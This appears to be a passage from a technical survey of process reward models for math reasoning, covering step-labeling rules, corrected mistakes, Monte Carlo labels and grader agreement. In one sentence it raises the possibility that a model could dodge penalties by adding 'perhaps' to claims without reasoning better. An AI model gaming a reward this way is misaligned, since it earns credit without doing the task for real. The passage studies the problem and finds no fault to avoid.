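This also lowers the score for the whole solution. Even if a PRM gives 0.05 only to step 3 and 0.95 to each of the other six steps, the product of the seven scores is only 0.04, compared with 0.70 for a seven-step solution with no mistakes and 0.95 for every step. A PRM that had fully learned to mark everything after the mistake as incorrect would also give steps 4 to 7 about 0.05 each, and the product would fall to about 0.0000003.

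Multiplying step scores penalizes long traces even when they contain no mistakes. Lightman and colleagues noticed a slight bias against solutions with more steps. Belkhiter and colleagues counted about 95 steps per MATH problem. If a trace of that length has only good steps, each scored 0.95, the product is 0.008, which is lower than the product for the seven-step trace with the mistake. Taking the minimum instead gives 0.95, which avoids the penalty for length but not the penalty for a mistake that is later corrected.

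### Learning the labels from final answers

Jia and colleagues also describe a way to train a PRM on this definition without anyone marking steps. The training data records only whether each final answer is right. They assume that a wrong answer means at least one prefix contains an error, and that a right answer means none does. The PRM gives each prefix an error probability *p*(*t*), and the method combines these into a prediction for the whole solution:

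Σ *w*(*t*) *p*(*t*), where *w*(*t*) = exp(*p*(*t*)/α) / Σ exp(*p*(*j*)/α).

Prefixes that look wrong get more weight, especially when α is small. Suppose a solution stops at step 4 with the answer 25, and its four prefixes have error probabilities of 0.05, 0.05, 0.95 and 0.95. Their plain average is 0.50, but the weighted sum is 0.69 with α = 1 and 0.94 with α = 0.2. Training moves the weighted sum toward 1 for wrong answers and toward 0 for right ones.

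Spreading the weight gives every prefix some influence on training. When the researchers instead used only the largest probability, following the maximum in the definition, the PRM gave almost every prefix a probability near zero until the last one. The last prefix contains the whole solution, so the PRM could predict the outcome from it without learning where the error was. The researchers prove that with a small enough α, and provided that correct prefixes don't occur too disproportionately in wrong solutions, the true prefix labels are the unique optimum of the training problem.

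In the main experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way averaged 40.2 on ProcessBench, against 27.8 for the same model trained on Monte Carlo labels for the same solutions. Another experiment used solutions from PRM800K and replaced the final-answer labels with a record of whether a person had found any error. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these labels scored 64.3, close to one trained on the human step labels. The two experiments used different base models, so better labels may explain only part of the rise. But the second shows that the method can locate errors surprisingly well when the label for each whole solution is accurate.

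Mistakes that are later corrected violate the assumption behind it. The divisibility trace has a right answer, so training would lower the PRM's error probability for all seven prefixes, even though the five that include step 3 contain an error by the paper's own definition.

Jia and colleagues acknowledge that models sometimes reach right answers through flawed reasoning. To test how well their method tolerates this, they replaced up to a fifth of the error-free solutions with faulty ones still labeled correct. The score fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. This is reassuring for short solutions, where this happens only occasionally, but a model that routinely tries things and corrects itself could leave errors in well over a fifth of its successful traces.

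### Guesses and assumptions

A solution can explore without making a mistake. Lightman and colleagues show a solution to a problem that asks for an odd number *t* between 0 and 23 such that *t*(*t* + 2) leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 23. The solution rewrites this as a condition on (*t* + 1)², tries *t* + 1 = 3 and reports that it fails. It then tries *t* + 1 = 5, which satisfies the condition but gives *t* = 4, notes that 4 isn't odd, and finds 17. The PRM accepted every step and ranked this solution first among 1,860. The first two guesses didn't give the answer, but the model never claimed that they did.

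So labels up to the first mistake needn't penalize a guess that the model presents as a guess. If step 3 of the divisibility trace had been "Perhaps the numbers divisible by both are the multiples of 60; let me test 30", it would have contained no error, and the model could have dropped the idea without a penalty. But a model could also avoid penalties by adding "perhaps" to its claims without reasoning any better.

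An example from *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to draw the line between guessing and relying on a guess. *LeanPRM* gets its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. A Claude model writes a proof as numbered sentences and pairs each sentence with a line of Lean code. Lean checks the code in order. The first step whose code fails and every later step count as incorrect, unless a second model judges that the fault lies only in the formal code. This method produced 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labeled steps, without human annotation.

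One of the theorems states that for any exponent *k* of at least 2 and any bound *N*, some number *n* larger than *N* divides the sum of the *k*th powers of its own divisors. Step 2 of the attempted proof sets *n* = 1 "as a first attempt". Lean accepts this because 1 is a legitimate candidate. Step 4 tries to show that 1 is larger than *N*, with the caveat that this need not be true, and Lean rejects it. Step 5 states that the sum for *n* = 1 is 1, which 1 divides. This is true and doesn't depend on step 4, but it is labeled incorrect because it comes after step 4.

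Under the rule used by Uesato and colleagues, an annotator could mark step 2 as the mistake, since no proof can succeed from there without undoing the choice of *n* = 1. Both readings are reasonable. Lean's label marks where the proof first relies on the bad guess, whereas the annotator's would mark the guess itself. If the model had instead followed step 2 with "That fails when *N* is 1 or more, so I need a larger number", it would have written nothing false.

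Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues deliberately kept this sort of recovery out of their data. They didn't show Lean's output to the model writing the proofs, because the model would have repaired its mistakes and left fewer to label. They also removed proofs in which words such as "invalid" or "does not follow" in the failing step would have given the label away. These choices are sensible for training a model to find errors in finished proofs, but they give that model few examples of writers noticing their own mistakes.

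Proof by contradiction is a harder case for any rule that treats false statements as errors. The solver assumes something false, derives an impossible result and concludes that the assumption was wrong. Under a literal reading of Jia and colleagues' definition, the assumption is an error because it is false and doesn't follow from anything earlier. A competent grader would accept it because the solver never asserted that it was true.

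Steps 3 and 5 of the divisibility trace could be rewritten as: "Suppose the numbers divisible by both 6 and 10 are exactly the multiples of 60. Then 30 is not divisible by both. But it is, so the supposition is false." This argument has the same false claim and counterexample as the original, but it contains no mistake. The model made a mistake in the original because it asserted the claim and used it in step 4 before testing it. A grader therefore has to track which statements are provisional, which is harder when the word "suppose" is several steps back.

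### True claims without enough support

A step can be true and still not follow from the steps before it. ProcessBench treats a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. LeanPRM labels the first step without adequate support as incorrect, even if it is true. For example, one proof about 1,985 numbers claims that they can be grouped into a certain number of matching pairs, and outlines an induction to show it. The claim is true, but Lean rejected the formal version of the argument, and the step is labeled as an unjustified assumption. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 found no error in the proof, while Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol placed the first error one step later.

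This difference may explain why success on one test doesn't carry over to the other. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on either their own Lean-labeled data or PRM800K, with the same number of updates. On their benchmark of 200 proofs, the Lean version got every step right in 74.7% of proofs, against 60.3% for the PRM800K version. On ProcessBench, the PRM800K version scored higher, at 83.0 against 74.9.

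They attribute most of the ProcessBench gap to the different treatment of unjustified steps, but haven't tested this directly. In a separate, longer training run, the number of times the verifier flagged a step before the official first error rose from 158 to 236 to 379. That fits their explanation, though the training data also changed between the first two counts. PRM800K's solutions also resemble those in ProcessBench more closely, which could account for some of the gap.

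Lean doesn't remove the need for judgment either. When Claude Opus 5 reviewed 30 steps labeled as unjustified assumptions without seeing the labels, it considered 13 true and adequately supported. The researchers think most of these were sound steps whose formal versions failed for technical reasons.

When a proof is incomplete, LeanPRM labels its final step incorrect, even if that step contains no error. One proof stops after its nineteenth step, "Let *S* denote the sum of all the *a_i*", without proving the theorem. That step only introduces a name, so it can't be false. All four commercial models accepted all nineteen steps, which is right in the sense that no sentence contains an error.

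### Approaches that lead nowhere

The last hard case is a sound approach that the solver abandons. Suppose someone starts the divisibility problem by listing every number from 1 to 100, checks the first dozen correctly, decides that this is too slow and switches to counting multiples. The abandoned steps are correct by Jia and colleagues' definition. Under PRM800K's rules, a labeler could rate them positive because they make some progress, neutral because listing is a poor method, or negative if listing seems unreasonable.

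Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VersaPRM*, address such steps explicitly. They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model find the first bad step in about 84,000 solutions to multiple-choice questions in fourteen subjects, including law, biology and history. Its instructions define three grades:

- **Good** steps are correct, easy to verify, appropriate in context and reasonable as problem-solving, even if they turn out to go in the wrong direction.
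- **OK** steps are correct and verifiable but redundant or only slightly helpful.
- **Bad** steps are incorrect, hard to verify, off-topic, or lead to dead ends, circular reasoning or unreasonable approaches.

The abandoned list fits both the "good" grade, as a logical approach that went in the wrong direction, and the "bad" grade, because it led to a dead end. The instructions don't specify which rule takes priority. A labeller who chooses "bad" would discard everything after the list, including a correct solution.

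Zeng and colleagues checked the labels by hand on a sample of 30 questions. They agreed with the Llama model on 83% of the solutions it had passed and 70% of those it had faulted. When they removed the definitions and the correct answer from the Llama model's instructions, agreement dropped to 7% and 62%. Because they removed both together, it isn't clear how much the definitions contributed, and knowing the correct answer could easily account for much of the difference.

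The labels were still useful for choosing among short solutions. With 16 solutions per question from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a plain majority vote was right 57.2% of the time. Weighting the votes by VersaPRM's scores raised this to 61.2%, while a PRM trained only on PRM800K reached 58.2%. The gain was largest in law, from 35.9% to 43.9%. Each vote was weighted by the solution's lowest step score, which worked better than using the average or the last score.

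The instructions also say that a good step can correct an earlier mistake, as step 5 of the divisibility trace does. But the Llama model reports only the first bad step, and the researchers discard everything after it. Once the model has flagged the claim about 60 in step 3, the correction in step 5 never becomes training data. The instruction about corrections can affect the training data only when the model has not flagged the original mistake.

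## Labels for the steps that follow a mistake

To give a PRM examples of good corrections, Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, labeled every step of long traces, including the steps that come after an error. They use two rules:

- **Error propagation.** If earlier steps are wrong, and the current step builds on them without correcting the mistake or starting a new approach, the current step is wrong too.
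- **Error cessation.** If earlier steps are wrong, but the current step corrects the mistake or introduces a new approach that contains no error, the current step is correct.

In the divisibility trace, steps 1 and 2 are correct and step 3 is wrong. Step 4 is also wrong, by error propagation, because it subtracts the 1 that came from step 3. Step 5 corrects the claim about 60, and steps 6 and 7 continue from the correction. The labels are therefore 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. This labeling counts valid arithmetic on a false premise as wrong, whereas ProcessBench leaves the status of step 4 open.

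An example from the paper shows how the rules label failed reflection. The model has to find which of five runners had the second highest average speed. In step 5, it divides 4 by 2.5 and gets 0.625 instead of 1.6. Step 6 ranks the runners using that figure. Steps 7 and 8 both begin with "Wait" and check the work, but step 7 repeats the wrong number and step 8 wrongly confirms it by dividing 2.5 by 4. The model finds the mistake only in step 9, and steps 10 and 11 confirm and state the right answer. Steps 5 to 8 get 0 and all the others get 1, so a step that checks earlier work gets 1 only if the check works.

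The labels came from o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and its instructions were less precise than the rules above. Under those instructions, any step after an error gets 0 unless it brings a correction or a new idea. Read literally, this would give 0 to steps 6 and 7 of the divisibility trace, because they come after the error in step 3 and neither corrects anything. But o1 didn't apply the instructions literally in the runner example, where it gave steps 10 and 11 a 1. The rules work only if an error stops counting once a later step has corrected it.

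A further instruction covers the last step of a trace, whose label depends on whether its answer matches the reference answer.

### How existing PRMs treat corrected solutions

Before training their own PRM, Yang and colleagues tested three existing ones on two sets of solutions, all with right final answers. In one set, every step was correct. In the other, the model had made mistakes and corrected them. The table gives the share of solutions that each PRM judged correct:

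| PRM | No wrong steps | Corrected mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 0.93 | 0.59 |

All three models accepted fewer solutions when the solutions contained a mistake that was later corrected, and the Math-Shepherd model accepted barely a quarter of these. The paper doesn't specify how step scores were combined into a verdict on the whole solution, so the result is hard to interpret. If the lowest step score decided the verdict, even a PRM that judged every step correctly would have rejected the solutions with corrections. Solutions with corrections are also likely to be longer and to come from harder problems, which could account for some of the drop.

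### Training a PRM on labels past the first mistake

Yang and colleagues found no open model that both wrote long traces and divided them into meaningful steps, so they had language models re-segment about 2,000 existing traces and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. That model then wrote solutions to problems from the MATH training set and from the AIME competitions of 1983 to 2023. The labelled solutions provided 1.7 million samples for training a 7-billion-parameter PRM.

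The PRM's test set contained 800 solutions to problems outside the training set, with step labels from o1 and human annotators. Precision is the share of steps approved by the PRM that were correct, recall is the share of correct steps that it approved, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

| PRM | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 0.850 | 0.806 | 0.828 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.634 | 0.972 | 0.768 |
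| Trained on PRM800K | 0.640 | 0.963 | 0.758 |
| Trained on Math-Shepherd data | 0.613 | 0.994 | 0.758 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 0.863 | 0.376 | 0.523 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 0.936 | 0.351 | 0.512 |

The scores of 0.76 and 0.77 are weaker than they look. The PRM with a recall of 0.994 approved nearly every correct step, but only 61.3% of the steps it approved were correct. So at most about 61% of the steps in the test are correct, and a grader that approved every step could score as much as 0.76. Only the new PRM scores clearly higher than 0.76.

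It also had an advantage because the same rules produced its training labels and the test labels, while the other PRMs learned different definitions of a correct step. The result shows that a PRM can learn to apply error propagation and error cessation, but not that these are the right rules.

Choosing among solutions is a more independent test. With 64 solutions per problem, selecting with the new PRM gave a right answer for 81.6% of 500 MATH problems, against 77.8% for the best existing PRM. On a set of olympiad problems it scored 51.0% against 45.8%, and on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME it tied for first at 26.7%. But each solution's score was the PRM's score for its final step, and the label for that step depends on the final answer, so a PRM could do well on this test just by identifying right answers.

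Another test used the PRM's intermediate scores to choose each next step from eight candidates as the model wrote. The PRM's lead was smaller in this test, at 75.0% against 74.0% on MATH and five problems against four on the AIME.

The most informative comparison is with labels that stop at the first mistake. Yang and colleagues retrained the PRM on the same solutions but dropped every label after the first error. They also trained a version with enough extra solutions to make up for the lost labels. These are the results when each PRM chose among 64 solutions:

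| Training labels | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 79.2% | 23.3% |
| Up to the first mistake | 78.0% | 20.0% |
| Up to the first mistake, with extra solutions | 79.2% | 16.7% |

On MATH, the later labels helped about as much as more labels of the old kind. On the AIME they did a little better, but the gap between 23.3% and 16.7% is only two problems, seven against five. The later labels save data because each solution yields more labels, but there is only weak evidence that the PRM learns something special about corrections from them. No version of the PRM was trained on labels that count every step after a mistake as wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm that rule does.

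The results on traces from a small distilled version of R1 are more encouraging. For each 2024 AIME problem, the researchers collected ten solutions, at most two of them correct, so picking one at random would succeed at most 20% of the time. The new PRM picked a correct solution for 53.3% of the problems when they split the traces at reflection words and 50.0% when they split at double line breaks. The best existing PRM scored 36.7% and 33.3%, respectively.

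The new PRM's lead also grew with the amount of reflection in the traces. It beat the average of the other PRMs by 0.4 points on GSM8K, where traces averaged 2.5 reflection words, and by 8.0 points on the AIME, where they averaged 12. This is consistent with the other PRMs mishandling corrections, although the AIME problems are also harder and their traces longer.

### Correctness as a property of the current argument

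Another way to handle a corrected mistake is to label the argument the model currently relies on, without the parts it has taken back. Jia and colleagues define an error label for each prefix and describe how to extend their definition in this way.

They represent the argument as a graph. Each node is a premise, an intermediate conclusion or the final answer, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the second was derived from the first. The graph contains an error if any node is false or doesn't follow from the nodes that lead to it. Adding nodes never removes an error, but a step can also change or delete nodes, which may leave the graph free of errors again.

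| Step | Change to the graph | Error in the graph? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Add the counts of 16 and 10 | No |
| 3 | Add "multiples of 60, so there is 1" | Yes |
| 4 | Add 25, derived from 16, 10 and 1 | Yes |
| 5 | Delete the claim about 60 and the total of 25; add "the least common multiple is 30" | No |
| 6 | Add "3 multiples of 30" | No |
| 7 | Add 23, derived from 16, 10 and 3 | No |

On this trace, error propagation and error cessation label a step correct exactly when the graph is free of errors after that step. Jia and colleagues would also grade each step by how it changes the predicted probability of an error. A step that lowers the probability improves the argument, one that raises it adds or worsens an error, and one that leaves it unchanged is neutral. Step 3 is bad, step 5 is good, and the rest, including step 4, are neutral. These grades distinguish making a mistake in step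 3 from continuing with it in step 4, which labeling both steps 0 does not do.

To apply the idea, someone would convert each prefix into a graph, write the graph out as an ordinary solution without backtracking, and give that solution to a PRM. The PRM wouldn't need to learn about corrections, but whoever builds the graph would have to understand them, which is most of the difficult judgment. For example, step 5 doesn't mention 25, so the builder must notice that this total depended on the claim about 60 and delete both. Jia and colleagues offer the idea as a conceptual extension and haven't tested it.

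*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* builds a simpler version into a trained PRM. Each prefix is either valid or contains an unresolved error, and the state can return to valid. For each step *t*, the PRM predicts a "break" probability α(*t*), that the step makes a valid argument invalid, and a "repair" probability β(*t*), that it makes an invalid argument valid. If *p*(*t*) is the probability that the argument is valid after step *t*, then

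*p*(*t*) = *p*(*t* − 1)(1 − α(*t*)) + (1 − *p*(*t* − 1))β(*t*).

Suppose *p* is 1 after step 2 of the divisibility trace, and the PRM gives step 3 a break probability of 0.9. Then *p* falls to 0.1. If step 4 has a break probability of 0.1 and a repair probability of 0.05, *p* stays low at about 0.14. If step 5 has a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.9, *p* rises to about 0.91.

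The human labels used for training come from PRM800K and stop at the first mistake, so they contain no repairs. The PRM has to learn about repairs from whole solutions, using the correctness of the final answer as the label for the final state. If the PRM gives a prefix a low probability of being valid but the final answer is right, training can raise either that probability or the repair probabilities of later steps. Fixing the repair probability at zero made the PRM worse in all four of the paper's evaluations, by 0.8 to 3.3 points. The largest drop was in beam search, which keeps several partial solutions and extends the ones that score best.

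The trained PRM's earlier scores have little effect on its later ones, however. Rearranging the formula gives *p*(*t*) = β(*t*) + (1 − α(*t*) − β(*t*))*p*(*t* − 1), so the factor in front of *p*(*t* − 1) measures how much the previous state matters, and its median was 0.092. At a step with that value, going from a certainly invalid argument to a certainly valid one raises the new score by only 0.09. The break and repair probabilities at such a step add up to about 0.91, so a harmless step with a break probability of 0.05 would have a repair probability of 0.86, even if it repaired nothing.

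The paper interprets these numbers as selective propagation, since the factor is much larger at some steps than at others. A simpler interpretation is that the PRM receives the whole text at every boundary and mostly scores each prefix without relying on its earlier scores. Allowing repairs clearly helps the PRM, but a high repair probability is weak evidence that a particular step corrected an error.

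### Cases the rules leave open

The divisibility trace is easy to label because it has one mistake and one clean correction. Partial corrections are harder. Suppose step 2 had given 9 multiples of 10, and step 5 corrected the claim about 60 but not the 9. Step 5 is a good step, and error cessation would probably give it 1, but the graph would still contain an error. Both labels are defensible because they describe different things, the step and the argument.

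A correction can also be only partly right. If step 5 said "Wait, 30 is divisible by both as well, so there are two such numbers", the observation would be true but the count would be wrong, because it overlooks 90. Under the instructions o1 received, any error in a step makes it wrong, so this step would get 0 even though the model is now closer to the answer. If step 5 said only "Wait, 30 is divisible by both, so that count is wrong", it would remove the false claim without replacing it, leaving the graph free of errors but incomplete. It is unclear whether such a step corrects the mistake in the sense that error cessation requires.

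False corrections are easier to label when the model adopts them. If it finished step 7 and then wrote "Wait, 90 isn't divisible by 6, so the answer is 24", that step would get 0, and a later step that restored 23 would get 1. Doubts are harder to label. The appendix to *Beyond the First Error* includes a geometry trace in which a point C lies on a 120° arc between A and B, and the model claims that the angle at C is 60°. The angle is actually 120°, half of the 240° arc it spans. The model writes "Wait, no", says that the angle is not necessarily 60°, and then concludes again that it is. If all of this is one step, it gets 0. If a new step starts after the doubt, the doubt could get 1 for being right, even though it doesn't correct the error.

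The same trace contains a mistake, a false angle at C, that doesn't affect the answer. The final calculation assigns coordinates to the triangle's three corners and finds the right area, 3√2/4, without using that angle. Under error cessation, this qualifies as a new approach. But in the graph, the false angle remains a node until the model retracts it, so the graph would still contain an error when the model reached the right answer. A grader could fix this by counting only the claims that the answer depends on, but it can't know which those are until the trace ends.

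Between the false angle and the final calculation, the model correctly works out that the circle's radius is √3, which doesn't depend on the angle. The step isn't wrong under the rule as the paper states it, because it doesn't build on the mistake, but it gets 0 under the instructions given to o1 unless o1 counts it as a new approach. The two versions of the rule therefore differ on true steps that have nothing to do with an earlier mistake, and such steps must be common in long traces.

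A model can also change its approach without saying so. After step 4 it might write "The numbers divisible by both are 30, 60 and 90, so the answer is 16 + 10 − 3 = 23", without mentioning 25 or the multiples of 60. Error cessation doesn't require the model to admit a mistake, so this step gets the label 1. Anyone building a graph has to infer that the new count replaces the old one, or the graph will contain two totals. This is easy in a five-line trace, but in one with hundreds of steps it can be hard to tell whether the model has abandoned a claim or will come back to it.

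### Ill-defined, or only hard to apply?

These cases show that some labels are open to dispute, and comparing graders gives some idea of how often disputes arise in practice. If a rule is clear but hard to apply, better reasoners should apply it more accurately, and disagreements should come mostly from graders overlooking different mistakes. Even excellent graders should disagree about the same steps if the rule is vague.

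Yang and colleagues had people review the labels that three language models produced under the same instructions. The reviewers accepted 96.3% of o1's labels, 72.6% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 66.8% of GPT-4o's, which suggests that labeling well depends heavily on reasoning ability. But the reviewers saw each verdict and its explanation before they decided, and in an ambiguous case they could accept a label they wouldn't have chosen themselves, so the 96.3% doesn't measure agreement between independent graders. Independent experts often disagreed even about the first error in ProcessBench's hardest solutions.

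*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) offers a better test. Several language models read a trace independently, and each marks steps as defective. The models then debate their findings, or another model merges them. The prompt includes a version of error propagation, under which a step that builds on an error is also defective. The paper evaluates the method on Hard2Verify, a set of 200 solutions to recent competition problems, with the wrong steps marked by people.

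One of the juries consisted of three runs of gpt-oss-120b with the same prompt. In this table, precision is the share of flagged steps that people had marked as wrong, and recall is the share of those wrong steps that the jury flagged. Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and the share of correct steps that the jury did not flag.

| How the jury decided | Precision | Recall | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
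| One run alone | 84.6–86.6 | 52.3–55.3 | 67.3–69.3 |
| Majority vote | 87.2 | 52.4 | 67.4 |
| Any run flagged the step | 80.8 | 74.1 | 80.2 |
| Debate | 80.8 | 78.6 | 82.3 |

Majority voting was no better than a single run, because the runs seldom flagged exactly the same steps. Combining all the flags raised recall by about 20 points and lowered precision by about 5. Most steps flagged by one run but not another were real errors according to the human labels, so the runs differed mainly because they missed errors. If "defective" had no clear meaning, combining the flags should have added many false alarms. Juries of different models showed the same pattern. On these solutions, the labels seem hard to apply but reasonably well defined. However, the solutions average only about nine steps and 2,000 tokens, far shorter than a long chain of thought on a hard problem.

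The results were much worse on DeltaBench, a set of 1,236 long traces from QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 in which people marked faulty sections, each a group of consecutive steps that deal with one subtask. The same jury found 63.6% of the marked sections, but people had marked only 16.8% of the sections it flagged. Precision is bound to be low when few sections are marked, so the false-alarm rate is a fairer comparison. Based on the published scores, the jury flagged about 40% of the unmarked sections, compared with about 14% of the unmarked steps in Hard2Verify. GPT-5.4, a far stronger judge than any single member of the jury, did about as well as the jury on DeltaBench, with a balanced F1 of 61.8 against 61.5.

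Different definitions could explain much of this. DeltaBench's scoring counts a section as faulty if annotators marked it wrong or not useful, so a sound approach that didn't help can count the same as a false claim. Under the jury's instructions, a different approach is not a flaw, but everything that builds on an error must be flagged. If DeltaBench's annotators marked only the section where each error arose, many of the jury's false alarms would be later sections that it correctly flagged under its instructions.

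DeltaBench's own scoring method partly avoids the problem by ignoring flags after the last marked section. The jury scored 47.9 by that method, compared with 40.8 for GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in DeltaBench's original tests.

Step boundaries are another source of disagreement. ReasonFlux-PRM, a PRM designed for long chains of thought, splits traces at every blank line, while Wang and colleagues split only at blank lines that follow the end of a sentence.

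They also record how serious each defect is, which offers a way to label recovered mistakes. They ran a jury on 1,920 traces that Nemotron 3 Super generated for the 2026 AIME. In one trace, step 21 contains the false claim that a set with the required property can't contain consecutive numbers. Step 22 gives the correct restriction, that the set can't contain three in a row. The jury flagged step 21 but rated the defect minor, so the label shows both that the step was wrong and that it did little harm. The benchmark scores don't reflect this distinction, because they count minor, major and fatal defects alike.

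Of the 3,384 defects in these traces, 111 were errors that the model corrected before they spread, and 927 were cases where it reasoned at length from a false premise and never corrected it. The jury found at least one real defect in about a third of the traces with right answers and in 97% of those with wrong answers. Nobody checked the individual findings, but they helped the model. On a second attempt at the flagged problems, it got 76.2% right when given a description of each defect and its severity, and 71.2% when given only the step numbers.

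Models don't necessarily need training on step labels to judge reasoning well. In *Is PRM Necessary?*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked reasoning models to find the first error in ProcessBench solutions. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.5 and QwQ-32B scored 83.7, while the best dedicated PRM, with 72 billion parameters, scored 78.3. QwQ-32B is less than half the size of that PRM, so size can't explain its higher score. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, because reasoning models can work through a solution before giving a verdict and ordinary PRMs don't.

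In a second experiment, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning on math problems, without step labels, and tested it during training. Its ProcessBench score and its accuracy at solving problems rose together. On GSM8K and MATH, the ProcessBench score rose sharply within the first 80 training steps, while accuracy improved more gradually.

Judging a solution also seems to depend partly on being able to solve the problem. DeepSeek-R1 judged 82% of solutions correctly when it could solve the problem itself and 69% when it couldn't. For Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, the figures were 73% and 31%. Some of the difference must come from the problems, since hard problems are harder both to solve and to grade. Still, these results support the view that much of the disagreement about step labels comes from graders who can't follow the mathematics.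 We can't tell from ProcessBench whether the same holds for steps after the first mistake.

Feng and colleagues also used the 72-billion-parameter PRM to choose among 64 solutions from each reasoning model, and it did no better than taking the most common answer. But they ranked each solution by its lowest step score, which penalizes solutions with corrected mistakes. When QwQ-32B judged its own solutions instead, its accuracy on the 2025 AIME rose from 76.7% to 80.0%, a gain of one problem.

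This self-assessment was unreliable on the hardest problems. QwQ-32B approved 55 of its 64 solutions to one Chinese olympiad problem, but only 2 of those 55 were right. DeepSeek-R1 approved 39 of its solutions to the same problem, and 10 of those were right. A model that approves so many wrong solutions would probably also give full marks to many corrections that fix nothing.

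## Correct as likely to succeed: Monte Carlo labels

A grader has to follow the mathematics to judge whether a step is true. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by defining the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". A completer, a model that finishes partly written solutions, continues from the step several times, and a program counts how often it reaches the correct answer. The idea comes from Monte Carlo tree search, in which a game-playing program judges a position by playing on from it many times.

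The procedure needs a problem with a known answer and a solution divided into steps. For each step *t*:

1. Give the completer the problem and steps 1 to *t*.
2. Sample *K* continuations, each ending in a final answer.
3. Count the continuations that reach the known answer. Call this number *c*.
4. Turn *c* into a label.

There are two common ways to do the last part. A soft label is the success rate:

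soft label = *c*/*K*.

A hard label records only whether the completer ever succeeded:

hard label = 1 if *c* ≥ 1, and 0 if *c* = 0.

The soft label estimates the prefix's value for that completer. The hard label is cruder, but it suits ordinary language-model training because the PRM only has to predict one of two tokens, which stand for "has potential" and "no potential". Math-Shepherd used hard labels for that reason. With Llemma, a 7-billion-parameter model, as the completer and *K* = 8, it labeled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems.

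The resulting PRM outperformed a reward model trained on final answers in two tests. When choosing among 256 solutions per problem from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, it picked a correct one for 44.5% of 500 MATH problems, compared with 40.4% for the final-answer reward model and 39.4% for taking the most common answer. Reinforcement learning with its step scores raised a Mistral model's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% using the final-answer reward model. So the labels contain information that final answers alone don't provide. But a PRM could do well on both tests by predicting whether a solution will reach the right answer, without being able to recognize a false statement.

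### One false step, two completers

Take the false claim about 60 in step 3 of the divisibility trace. Suppose one completer often notices the mistake and reaches 23 in 36% of its continuations from that point. Another nearly always accepts the claim and reaches 23 in only 2%. If a completer succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *K* independent continuations succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. This is how often the false step would get the hard label "correct":

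| Completer | Success rate | *K* = 4 | *K* = 8 | *K* = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often repairs the mistake | 36% | 83% | 97% | Over 99.9% |
| Rarely repairs it | 2% | 8% | 15% | 73% |

With eight continuations, the same false sentence passes 97% of the time with one completer and 15% of the time with the other. Taking more samples doesn't help. Any completer that can recover at all will eventually do so once, so its hard labels for step 3 approach 1 as *K* grows. Soft labels converge with more samples, but to 0.36 for one completer and 0.02 for the other.

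Math-Shepherd reports signs of this in a comparison with hand-labeled steps, 160 in total, from GSM8K solutions. With Llama 2 70B as the completer, hard labels matched the human labels on 86% of steps at *K* = 4. Agreement then fell as *K* increased, which the paper attributes to false positives. Soft labels moved closer to the human labels as *K* increased, though PRMs trained on the two kinds of label performed about equally well.

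Hard labels can also mark true steps as incorrect. If a problem is so difficult that the completer succeeds only 10% of the time from a sound prefix, there is a 43% chance that all eight continuations will fail and the step will be labeled 0.

Requiring more than one success reduces false positives but also rejects more true steps. If a step needed at least five successes out of eight, the completer that often repairs mistakes would approve step 3 only 12% of the time. But a true step in a harder problem can also have a success rate of 36%, and the same threshold would reject it 88% of the time. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, tried thresholds from one eighth to seven eighths on 3 million training samples. Their PRMs got worse at both finding errors and choosing solutions as the threshold rose, so they recommend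 counting a step as correct if any continuation succeeds.

The label on step 3 can also determine whether the rest of the trace is kept. Zhang and colleagues discard every step after the first 0 because they consider steps after an error irrelevant. If the weak completer gives step 3 a 0, the PRM's training data leaves out the correction in step 5. If the strong completer gives steps 3 and 4 a 1 each, the PRM learns that all seven steps are correct. Neither set of labels shows that the model made a mistake and fixed it.

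### How far completers agree

Yang and colleagues measured how much the choice of completer affects the labels on long traces. They fine-tuned a Qwen model and a Llama model on the same data, then used both to assign hard labels to the steps of 1,000 solutions written by the Qwen model. The labels matched on 79% of steps. They also sorted the solutions into ten groups by number of steps, and agreement declined as the solutions got longer.

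Some of the remaining 21% comes from random sampling rather than differences between the models, since even a single completer would give some steps different labels if it were run twice. With eight continuations and a success rate of 10%, two runs give different hard labels 49% of the time. At a success rate of 36%, they differ about 5% of the time. Sampling could also explain the decline with length, if longer solutions belong to harder problems where success is rarer. Whatever the cause, the labels are less dependable on long traces, where they are most needed.

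Monte Carlo labels also take a lot of compute. Yang and colleagues used about 23,040 A100 GPU-hours to label nearly a million steps with eight continuations each, or more than 80 GPU-seconds per step.

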